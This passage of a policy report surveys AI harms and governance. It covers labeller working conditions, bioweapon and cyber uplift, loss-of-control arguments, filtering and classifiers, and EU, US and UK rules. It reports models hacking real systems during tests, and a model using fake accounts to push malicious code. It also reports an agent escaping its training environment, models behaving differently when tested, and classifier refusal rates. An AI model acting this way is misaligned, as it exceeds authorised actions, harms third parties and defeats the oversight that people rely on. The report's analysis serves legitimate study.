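In the best-known case, which concerns ChatGPT, Time magazine reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had paid the outsourcing company Sama to label descriptions of sexual abuse and violence. The contracts set a rate of $12.50 an hour, of which the workers in Kenya took home between $1.32 and $2. Sama said the rate also had to cover its other costs.

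Pay can be low in rich countries too. In 2025 the Communications Workers of America, a union, and the campaign group TechEquity published a survey of 160 American data workers. Their median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year, and a quarter relied on public assistance. The survey was small and may have attracted people with complaints. Specialists can earn far more. Mercor, a company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals to train models, said in 2025 that its contractors earned over $85 an hour on average.

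Data workers often have insecure contracts. In March 2024 Remotasks, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, abruptly stopped offering work in Kenya, and people who depended on it lost their income. In 2025 the contractor GlobalLogic dismissed more than 200 people who had rated answers from Google's AI products, some of whom had been campaigning for better pay.

Most of the evidence on mental health comes from social media moderators, who review similar material. In 2024 Spence and colleagues reported that more than a quarter of the content moderators they surveyed had moderate to severe psychological distress. Those who saw disturbing content more often were more distressed, although supportive colleagues weakened the link. In Kenya, a psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators. These diagnoses are strong evidence of serious injury,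 but they can't be used to estimate how common it is because the moderators were taking part in a lawsuit.

### What standards, unions, courts and laws have achieved

Supplier standards can work quickly, because a developer only has to put them in a contract. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large AI companies, published guidelines in 2021 that call for at least a local living wage, clear instructions and a way to complain. DeepMind tried them and described the results the following year. But the guidelines are voluntary, and an outsourcing company that follows them can lose business to a cheaper one. Outside inspection can reveal how far a company falls short. Fairwork, a research project based in Oxford, gave Sama 5 points out of 10 in 2023.

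Employers can also show reviewers images in grey instead of colour. Two Google researchers, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, reported in 2019 that this reduced the images' emotional impact. It is cheap, but it does not help workers who have to read descriptions of abuse. They need limits on their daily exposure and the right to refuse a task without losing pay.

In 2023, 150 workers in Nairobi voted to form a union for content moderators, and Kenyan data labellers later set up their own association. These groups can help members compare pay and bring complaints. But the developer, which controls the budget, can say that it is not the employer, as Google did in response to the dismissals at GlobalLogic.

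Kenyan courts have begun to test that defence. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that moderators could sue Facebook's owner, Meta, in Kenya even though an outsourcing company had employed them. The court did not decide whether Meta was responsible for their injuries. In the United States, Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to more than 11,000 moderators and to provide better access to counselling. Each moderator was to receive at least $1,000, which does not pay for much treatment.

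European law protects workers inside the EU more than those outside it. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to adopt rules that presume a platform's workers are employees when the platform controls how they work. The rules cover only work done in the EU, so they don't protect a labeller in Nairobi. A separate directive requires companies to look for abuses in their supply chains, but in December 2025 EU lawmakers agreed to restrict it to very large companies and delay it until July 2029.

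### Are these jobs better than the alternatives?

Outsourcing companies reply that they bring formal work to places where it is scarce, and there is good evidence for this. In a randomised trial in Nairobi, Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft found that young people who received Sama's training and a referral for a job there later earned more than a comparison group. Closing such projects can also hurt the workers it is meant to protect. When Sama ended its work for OpenAI early, some of the labellers lost their jobs and others moved to tasks that paid less.

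The trial is a reason to keep the jobs, but it did not test whether they have to pay so little or expose workers to so much disturbing material. OpenAI's contracts with Sama for labelling disturbing text were worth about $200,000 in total, while developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI could have tripled the workers' pay and funded years of counselling without noticeably affecting its budget.

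## What is being done about the risks that the typology calls speculative?

Domínguez Hernández and colleagues treated extreme risks as speculative in 2024, but that label fits less well in late 2026. Nobody has shown that a foundation model caused mass deaths or permanently escaped human control, so the worst outcomes are still projections. But companies and government testers have recorded some of the steps that could lead to them, and a few of those steps affected real people.

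### Biological weapons

The fear is that a model could give someone with little training help that once required an expert. So far, the only evidence observed is of attempts. Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In a statement reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he writes that the company has seen and blocked potential attempts to use its models for bioweapons. Outsiders cannot check how serious the attempts were.

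Amodei also mentions worrying results from uplift trials, which compare people who have a model with people who don't. In a trial Anthropic reported in May 2025, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, against 25% for those with only the internet.

Producing a weapon takes much more than a good written plan, though. In a trial that Hong and colleagues reported in 2026, 153 beginners attempted laboratory tasks resembling steps in producing a virus. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of those with language models and 6.6% of those with just the internet. So few people finished in either group that the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit from AI, and the models dated from mid-2025.

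According to Inside Privacy, the International AI Safety Report likewise finds substantial uncertainty about how much these abilities raise the real-world risk, because making such weapons involves practical barriers. Better evidence is hard to get. ASIS, an association of security professionals, quotes the report's warning that researchers who study how AI could help with weapons, or publish their results, may accidentally break security laws or treaties. Governments also classify much of the relevant data. The shortage of public evidence is therefore a poor reason to conclude that the danger is small.

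Like chatbots, AI tools built for biology can be misused. Bengio and colleagues report that 23% of the best-performing biological tools have high potential for misuse and that 61.5% of those are fully open source, so about one in seven of the best-performing tools is both risky and free to download. Only 3% of the 375 biological tools surveyed had any safeguards.

### Large-scale cyberattacks

AI-assisted cyberattacks have already caused harm. ASIS reports that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers use general-purpose AI in their attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work.

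In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report judged that AI could not reliably carry out a long attack without human help, according to TechInformed. Models improved quickly after that. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in April, was the first language model that could automatically find many severe software vulnerabilities. Defenders can use the same ability to find vulnerabilities before attackers do and repair them.

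Claude models have also broken into real computer systems by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases, all during hacking tests built by the same outside company. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. At least one other developer has had such problems. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) discusses an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

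An attack that shuts down a national power grid or many hospitals at once remains a projection. Intrusions so far have been limited, and an attacker would need to reach many well-defended systems at the same time.

### Loss of human control

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the usual reasoning for how this could happen:

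1. People cannot specify exactly what they want, so an AI system ends up with goals that differ from theirs.
2. Staying switched on and gaining resources help with almost any goal, so a capable system will tend to seek both.
3. AI that improves AI could quickly become far more capable than humans.
4. When people notice the mismatch and try to correct the system, it resists.
5. By then it is capable enough to win.

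Something close to the first step has been observed. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

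The model was pursuing the task AISI had set, using methods AISI did not want. That is different from seeking power for itself, so the incident offers less support for the second step.

The evidence for the fourth step is an expert judgement based on tests and company records. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates advanced models, assessed whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", in which they run without the company's knowledge or permission. According to the summary in URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one but could not have made it very robust. The third step has not happened in full, and the fifth is entirely a projection.

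### Does behaviour in tests predict harm?

Some researchers think this line of reasoning is mistaken. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute called the idea that AI could destroy humanity very unlikely and speculative, and said she did not believe a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values. Swoboda and colleagues also examine a "checkpoints" argument, which holds that people would have many chances to intervene before a catastrophe. A separate objection is that such worries distract from present harms, but this concerns priorities rather than how likely the danger is.

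Sceptics can also object that the tests are artificial, because testers switch off safeguards and assign a hacking task before reporting that the model hacked something. In the four intrusions, Claude had reason to believe its targets were imaginary. Anthropic initially took a similar view, calling the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" in a letter to Congress that Mowshowitz lists among a critic's complaints. By the end of August, however, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

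Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that models can distinguish tests from ordinary use and change their behaviour in response. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness of being tested.

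A bad test result is therefore more informative than a good one. It proves that the model is capable of the behaviour, though it doesn't show how often the behaviour will occur in normal use. The checkpoints argument has some support too, since people noticed these incidents and responded, though sometimes slowly. One of the four intrusions took place in January 2026, and Anthropic did not discover it until August.

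### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

Anthropic now publishes regular assessments of the danger from its own models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) estimated a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned models, which pursue unintended goals, would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. In August 2026 the company raised its estimate from "very low" to "low", partly because of the cybersecurity incidents.

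Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) mainly argues that the company's models probably lack the ability to do great harm in secret, that they are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment that affects all their behaviour, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if the models did go wrong.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's verdict in October. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, but they based this mainly on the first part of the case, the models' limited capabilities, and put much less weight on alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public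 version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because models keep getting more capable. Anthropic lists as limitations of its analysis that its models might have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes and that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow. In either case, METR would lose the reason it mostly relied on and be left with the ones it found weak.

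### Removing hazardous material from training data

A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). A program flagged training documents that contained terms connected with biological threats. A trained classifier then checked the flagged documents, so that the developer would not have to discard every text that mentioned a virus. The researchers removed the hazardous documents and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the rest.

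The filtered models knew much less about biological threats, and the researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. It was also hard to undo, as the models withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, at least ten times as much as models with earlier protections had. This resistance matters most for models whose weights anyone can download.

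Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues had tried to build this kind of protection in *Self-Destructing Models* (2023). They trained a small language model to be difficult to adapt to one harmful task, identifying people's gender, while it could still learn to classify their professions. This largely worked, but they tested it on only one narrow harmful task.

Filtering keeps hazardous knowledge out of a model's weights, but the model may still be able to use a hazardous document that it can read. Nobody has shown how well filtering works in the largest models, which might reconstruct some of the missing knowledge from ordinary science. A filter can also achieve less than its headline figure suggests. Anthropic reported in 2025 that filtering had reduced a model's harmful capabilities by 33%, but the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about weapons had only fallen from 33.7% to 30.8%.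 Guessing would score 25%, so the 33% was the share of the model's small advantage over guessing that the filter had removed.

The method also suits biology better than the other two dangers. Much of what a hacker needs to know is ordinary programming, and a model could still pursue a task by harmful means no matter which documents were removed.

### Classifiers that block dangerous requests

A misuse classifier works like an output filter, but it checks users' requests as well as the model's answers. The best-known results are in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, who tested Claude on 10,000 machine-written prompts designed to get past its safety training. Adding classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%.

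The protection required 23.7% more computing power and made the system refuse an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests. In January 2026, Anthropic described a version that needed less computing power and refused only 0.05%. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million requests a day would still refuse 50,000 of them, almost all from people with harmless questions, including some who work on vaccines.

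A classifier protects people only while it is running. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers' coverage for eleven months, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Experiments that measure a classifier's error rate do not detect gaps of this kind. Regularly checking that the classifiers covered every route to the model would have been more useful here than making them more accurate.

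### Capability thresholds

Developers of the most advanced models also set capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. Each developer names a dangerous ability, chooses tests for it, and decides which safeguards must be in place before it uses or releases a model with that ability. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, so they released the models with stronger safeguards. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4 after the trial in which participants' plans improved so much.

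This approach lets a company act before anyone proves that harm will occur, but it depends on whether the company can tell when it has reached a threshold. Anthropic expects AI that speeds up AI research to become a serious concern once progress is twice as fast as it was before AI began to help. In August the company reported that this had not happened, though it was less confident than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold by mid-July.

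A company can also change its own thresholds. In its August report, Anthropic announced changes to two of them, for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. An update may well correct a poor definition, but it makes the framework a weaker promise. The critic Nathan Calvin objects that the latest version of Anthropic's policy drops the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally when it cannot show that the risk is acceptable. Amodei replies that the company needed flexibility and argues that it has more influence on the rest of the industry when its models are among the best. That is a reasonable argument for keeping up with competitors, but it doesn't help outsiders predict when Anthropic would stop.

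### Restricted release and outside testing

Developers can also delay a model or limit who may use it. Amodei says delaying Mythos was one of the safety measures that cost Anthropic business. The company now offers Fable, a version with strong safeguards, to the public, while organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. This gives defenders a head start, but it also means a company decides which researchers get access.

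Delaying release does not reduce the risk inside the company. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic's staff were already making heavy use of Model 2, a more capable unreleased system, in August. A developer's own computers are among the most dangerous places to run AI agents that could sabotage research or copy themselves without permission.

Outside testers can look for faults that a developer misses or would prefer not to publicise. Before Mythos 5 was released in June, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. It solved some that no public model had solved, so the tests could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

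Outside scrutiny also helped uncover the January intrusion. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test records and found three incidents. It noticed that the search had missed some records only when it was gathering material to share with METR, and those records contained the fourth incident. The company then scanned 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

But outside testers depend on the company's cooperation. Jurkovic and colleagues based their October review solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it removed nothing. METR had far more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the details could speed up other developers. As a result, readers cannot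 check most of the reasoning behind METR's published conclusions.

Testing before release also leaves out evidence from public use. When METR (2026) agreed in March that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, it noted that it was confident partly because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A gradual release can provide some of that evidence while exposing fewer people to the risk.

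### The proposal for shared capability limits

A company that pauses alone may lose business to competitors that carry on. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped its closed training environment, and that the pause hurt its ability to compete. On 30 November its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that all the leading developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits could rise as safety methods improve, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

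To compare models, they suggest perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its usual definition is:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ), and perplexity = e^L

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and L is the loss. If a model gives every correct token a probability of 1 in 8, its perplexity is 8. If that probability rises to 1 in 4, its perplexity falls to 4. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed the measure a week earlier and published scores that fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity as defined above cannot be less than 1, so these scores must use a different scale.

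Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss would be a flawed basis for a limit. Loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in their ability to hack a computer. A limit on loss would also encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning instead, and Kaplan thinks the measure is easy to game.

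Pachocki called for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so the two companies may be able to agree on a combination. Tests of specific dangers, such as hacking or help with biological weapons, would cover some of what loss misses. But OpenAI's proposal does not include a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules. Checking would matter even for a simple measure like loss, because a model's score depends on the text its developer chooses for the test.

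## Which harms do laws and official frameworks cover?

OpenAI's proposed limits would bind only the companies that agreed to them, but some governments already impose duties on developers. Lawmakers must decide which harms these duties cover. One California law, for example, covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, so it does not apply to a hiring tool that rejects 50,000 qualified applicants.

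Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argued in 2024 that policymakers paid too much attention to extreme risks and too little to social harms. Their evidence came mainly from summits and declarations. Several laws have taken effect since then, so the claim can now be tested against binding rules too.

### How the EU AI Act defines systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act mostly sorts AI by what people use it for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and nudification tools. The Act also requires testing and documentation of systems for a longer list of high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, scoring exams and deciding who can get a loan. Most of these rules concern harms to individuals and social groups.

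Foundation models, which the Act calls general-purpose AI models, have separate rules because nobody knows all their uses in advance. Developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce "systemic risk". Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk has three features:

- It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or foreseeable damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
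- It can spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model.

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

The terms "fundamental rights" and "society as a whole" could cover nearly every harm in the 2024 typology, but the requirement that a risk be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models may exclude many of them. Bone and colleagues found age bias in models small enough to run on a single chip, so a developer could argue that such bias does not meet this requirement.

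Recital 110 of the AI Act supports a broader reading. It lists harmful bias, disinformation and damage to privacy alongside weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. It also treats systemic risk as growing with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. But recitals only guide how a law is interpreted and do not create duties.

### The four risks that every signatory must assess

The details are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts drafted for the Commission. A developer can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code or by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

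Under that chapter, every signatory with a model in the systemic-risk class must assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that the model makes easier or more damaging
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure
- harmful manipulation, where persuasion or deception distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers

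AI safety researchers most stress the dangers of weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks. The Code's definition of manipulation mentions damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights, so manipulation is partly a social harm.

For any other harm, the company decides whether the risk is systemic. Suppose a developer is considering age bias in hiring:

1. It compiles a list of risks that might be systemic, drawing on examples in the Code. These include discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage, concentration of power and non-consensual intimate images, so age bias should at least come up.
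2. It analyses each risk against the three features in the Act's definition. It also considers matters such as how quickly the harm could spread and whether anyone could reverse it.
3. If it concludes that age bias is systemic, it has to develop scenarios, test the model, estimate the risk and decide whether the risk is acceptable, just as it must for biological weapons. If it concludes that age bias is not specific to advanced capabilities, it can stop there.

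The Code mentions "discriminatory bias" again in a list of tendencies that could be a source of systemic risk. A developer might therefore have to study bias as a possible cause of some larger harm without having to treat it as a harm in itself.

### What critics said about the drafts

Most of the criticism followed the third draft, in March 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that EU lawmakers accused the drafters of presenting duties that were mandatory under the Act as "entirely voluntary". These duties included testing whether a model could enable widespread discrimination or spread disinformation. Nine months before Grok produced its sexualised images of real people, the letter *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) objected that the draft had also moved child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images to a voluntary appendix.

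The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, pointed out in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that Recital 110 expressly mentions bias and privacy, yet neither was among the risks the draft selected. The AI company Hugging Face, in *EU AI Act* (2025), criticised the draft for enshrining two of the "most problematic" categories of systemic risk while weakening transparency.

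Opinions of the final version were milder. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act for the European Parliament, said he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The human rights group WITNESS said the text was more balanced than earlier drafts but still put companies' interests ahead of requests for stronger rights protections.

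The final Code requires signatories to look for other systemic risks and deal with any they find, so it would be unfair to call it "entirely voluntary". The critics' main point still stands, though, because a company must assess the risk of loss of control whatever it thinks of the danger, but can use its own judgement to leave discrimination out of its assessment.

### What is in force in Europe

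Until last summer, the duties on stand-alone high-risk uses and the Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models were both due to start on 2 August 2026. National Law Review reports that the Digital Omnibus amendments, which came into force on 27 July, postponed the duties on these stand-alone uses, including employment and credit, to 2 December 2027. Some other high-risk systems have until 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

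The Commission can therefore already fine a developer that fails to assess how its model might help someone make a weapon, but an employer with a biased hiring tool has another year before the Act's main duties apply. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that certain deployers of high-risk systems will also have to assess the impact on fundamental rights from December 2027. The Commission is still collecting comments on the form these deployers will use.

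Job applicants still have some protection during the delay because European equality and data protection law continues to apply. The Omnibus also gave companies a wider legal basis for using sensitive personal data to detect bias. An auditor may need that data to compare groups.

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate a general-purpose model, restrict access to it, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement was about to begin, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

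So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Mätzler, reports that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. It has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, where these affected the EU, and what they changed afterwards. Uuk also describes an open letter warning that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations and urging the EU to build the capacity to check them.

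### NIST's 12 risks and the order to remove three subjects

The main American framework is voluntary. In July 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *Generative AI Profile*, a supplement to the agency's general AI Risk Management Framework. It covers 12 risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- false statements that a model presents confidently
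- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- loss of privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias and uniformity
- poor relationships between people and AI, such as excessive trust or emotional attachment
- damage to the reliability of public information
- weak information security
- violations of intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- faults in components that come from other suppliers

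Only NIST's weapons category is mainly about extreme risk. NIST deliberately chose risks for which there was already evidence and left out speculative ones from more advanced future systems.

The profile then suggests more than 200 actions and labels each with the risks it addresses. For environmental impacts, for example, it suggests measuring or estimating the energy and water that a model uses in training and operation. The actions for harmful bias include comparing the system's performance across demographic groups.

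In July 2025 the White House directed NIST, in *America's AI Action Plan*, to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the general framework. NIST had not published a revised framework by the end of that year. The same cuts to the profile would affect three of its 12 risks: harmful bias, environmental impacts and the reliability of public information.

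Removing a subject from a voluntary document can affect court cases, even though it does not make discrimination legal. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially follows the latest version of NIST's profile or a similar recognised framework. If NIST dropped a risk from the profile, a company could ignore that risk and still claim to have followed the profile.

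The administration still wanted developers to prevent bias, but a different kind. On the day it published the plan, President Trump also ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality".

### California's numerical threshold

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that American federal policy shifted towards deregulation while state legislatures passed a record number of AI bills. The most important state law on extreme risk is California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to either of these results in a single incident:

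- the death or serious injury of more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property

The model must also do at least one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

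The law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation.

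A numerical threshold is easier to apply than a phrase such as "society as a whole", but limiting it to a "single incident" excludes many harms that build up gradually. If criminals used a model to steal $100 from each of 20 million people, the total loss would be $2 billion, twice the threshold. But if each theft counted as a separate incident, none would reach it. A hundred deaths after a hundred separate conversations with a chatbot would not reach the threshold for deaths either.

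California covers some of these harms in laws other than Senate Bill 53, including those on companion chatbots and hiring, but those laws apply mainly to the companies that operate a chatbot or use a hiring tool. The developer of the underlying model has no comparable duty to publish a plan for preventing discrimination.

### Federal access to models and the FTC inquiry

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the resulting system works like licensing, even though the order disclaims any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI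 limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

By early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The public therefore cannot tell which harms would lead officials to delay a model. Export controls exist largely to protect national security, so officials would be unlikely to use them because of bias or damage to mental health.

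The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts on a different basis, consumer protection law. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations, and it reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

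Without a new AI law, the FTC can act against deceptive practices, and against unfair ones that cause consumers substantial injury they cannot reasonably avoid, unless the benefits outweigh the injury. These powers can cover privacy breaches and false promises about how well a company controls its most dangerous models. They are less useful for people who are not the company's customers, such as residents near a data centre.

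### What left the remit of Britain's institute

When Britain's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2023, it planned to evaluate privacy harms, biased outputs, systemic discrimination and effects on democracy, as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The work on weapons and cyberattacks continued, and a new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI, including fraud and child sexual abuse.

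The change removed some social harms from the institute's remit and gave others more weight. Fraud and child abuse imagery mostly harm individuals, but they fit the emphasis on security because they are crimes. Some other social research also continued. The institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* included findings on how many people in Britain use AI for emotional support.

When the institute changed its name, it had no legal power to demand a model or stop its release, so it depended on companies' cooperation. Binding British law deals mostly with social harms. For example, Ofcom can fine X over intimate images under the Online Safety Act, and a rejected applicant can sue an employer under the Equality Act.

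### What a mapping of 1,000 documents found

The rules described so far are prominent, and a different selection might give a different impression. The MIT AI Risk Initiative and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have tried to cover far more rules. They published their latest results in April 2026 (CSET, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, 2026).

The team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify more than 1,000 laws, bills, standards and other documents from CSET's archive. For each of the 24 subdomains in the MIT AI Risk Repository, the model labeled each document as not covering the risk, mentioning it briefly, or describing clear measures against it. CSET explains that the team chose this model after a trial in which five models and six human reviewers classified the same six documents.

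The documents most often covered security weaknesses in AI systems, failures of governance, unreliable performance, privacy, and lack of transparency. They least often covered the welfare of AI systems, interactions among many AI systems, the devaluation of human work, the concentration of power, and environmental harm.

These results provide little evidence about the rest of the world because most of the documents come from the United States, mainly from the federal level. Most are also classed as binding law, but MIT AI Risk Initiative researchers found that only 43% of those were enacted, while 46% were defunct and the rest were proposals.

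The language model also tended to report coverage where there was none, especially when a document used general governance terms. An earlier results page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, states that the high rank of "governance failure" could not be trusted because the model badly misinterpreted the term. Six documents are too few to measure such errors well, and a fuller validation study is still under way.

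*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) analyses 684 federal documents from the same project. The table shows some of its counts. "Detailed" means a document describes specific measures, usually in at least a paragraph.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
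| Unreliable performance | 261 | 71 |
| Privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 130 | 50 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 82 | 24 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human wishes | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 1 |

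More documents mention dangerous capabilities than discrimination, but almost as many cover discrimination in detail as cover dangerous capabilities in detail. AI that pursues its own goals, the central worry about loss of control, gets no more mentions than environmental harm. The most common subjects, security and reliability, matter for both ordinary faults and catastrophes.

Either fraud or weapons appears in 160 documents, and the other appears in 112. It is unclear which count belongs to which risk because the paper's appendix swaps their definitions.

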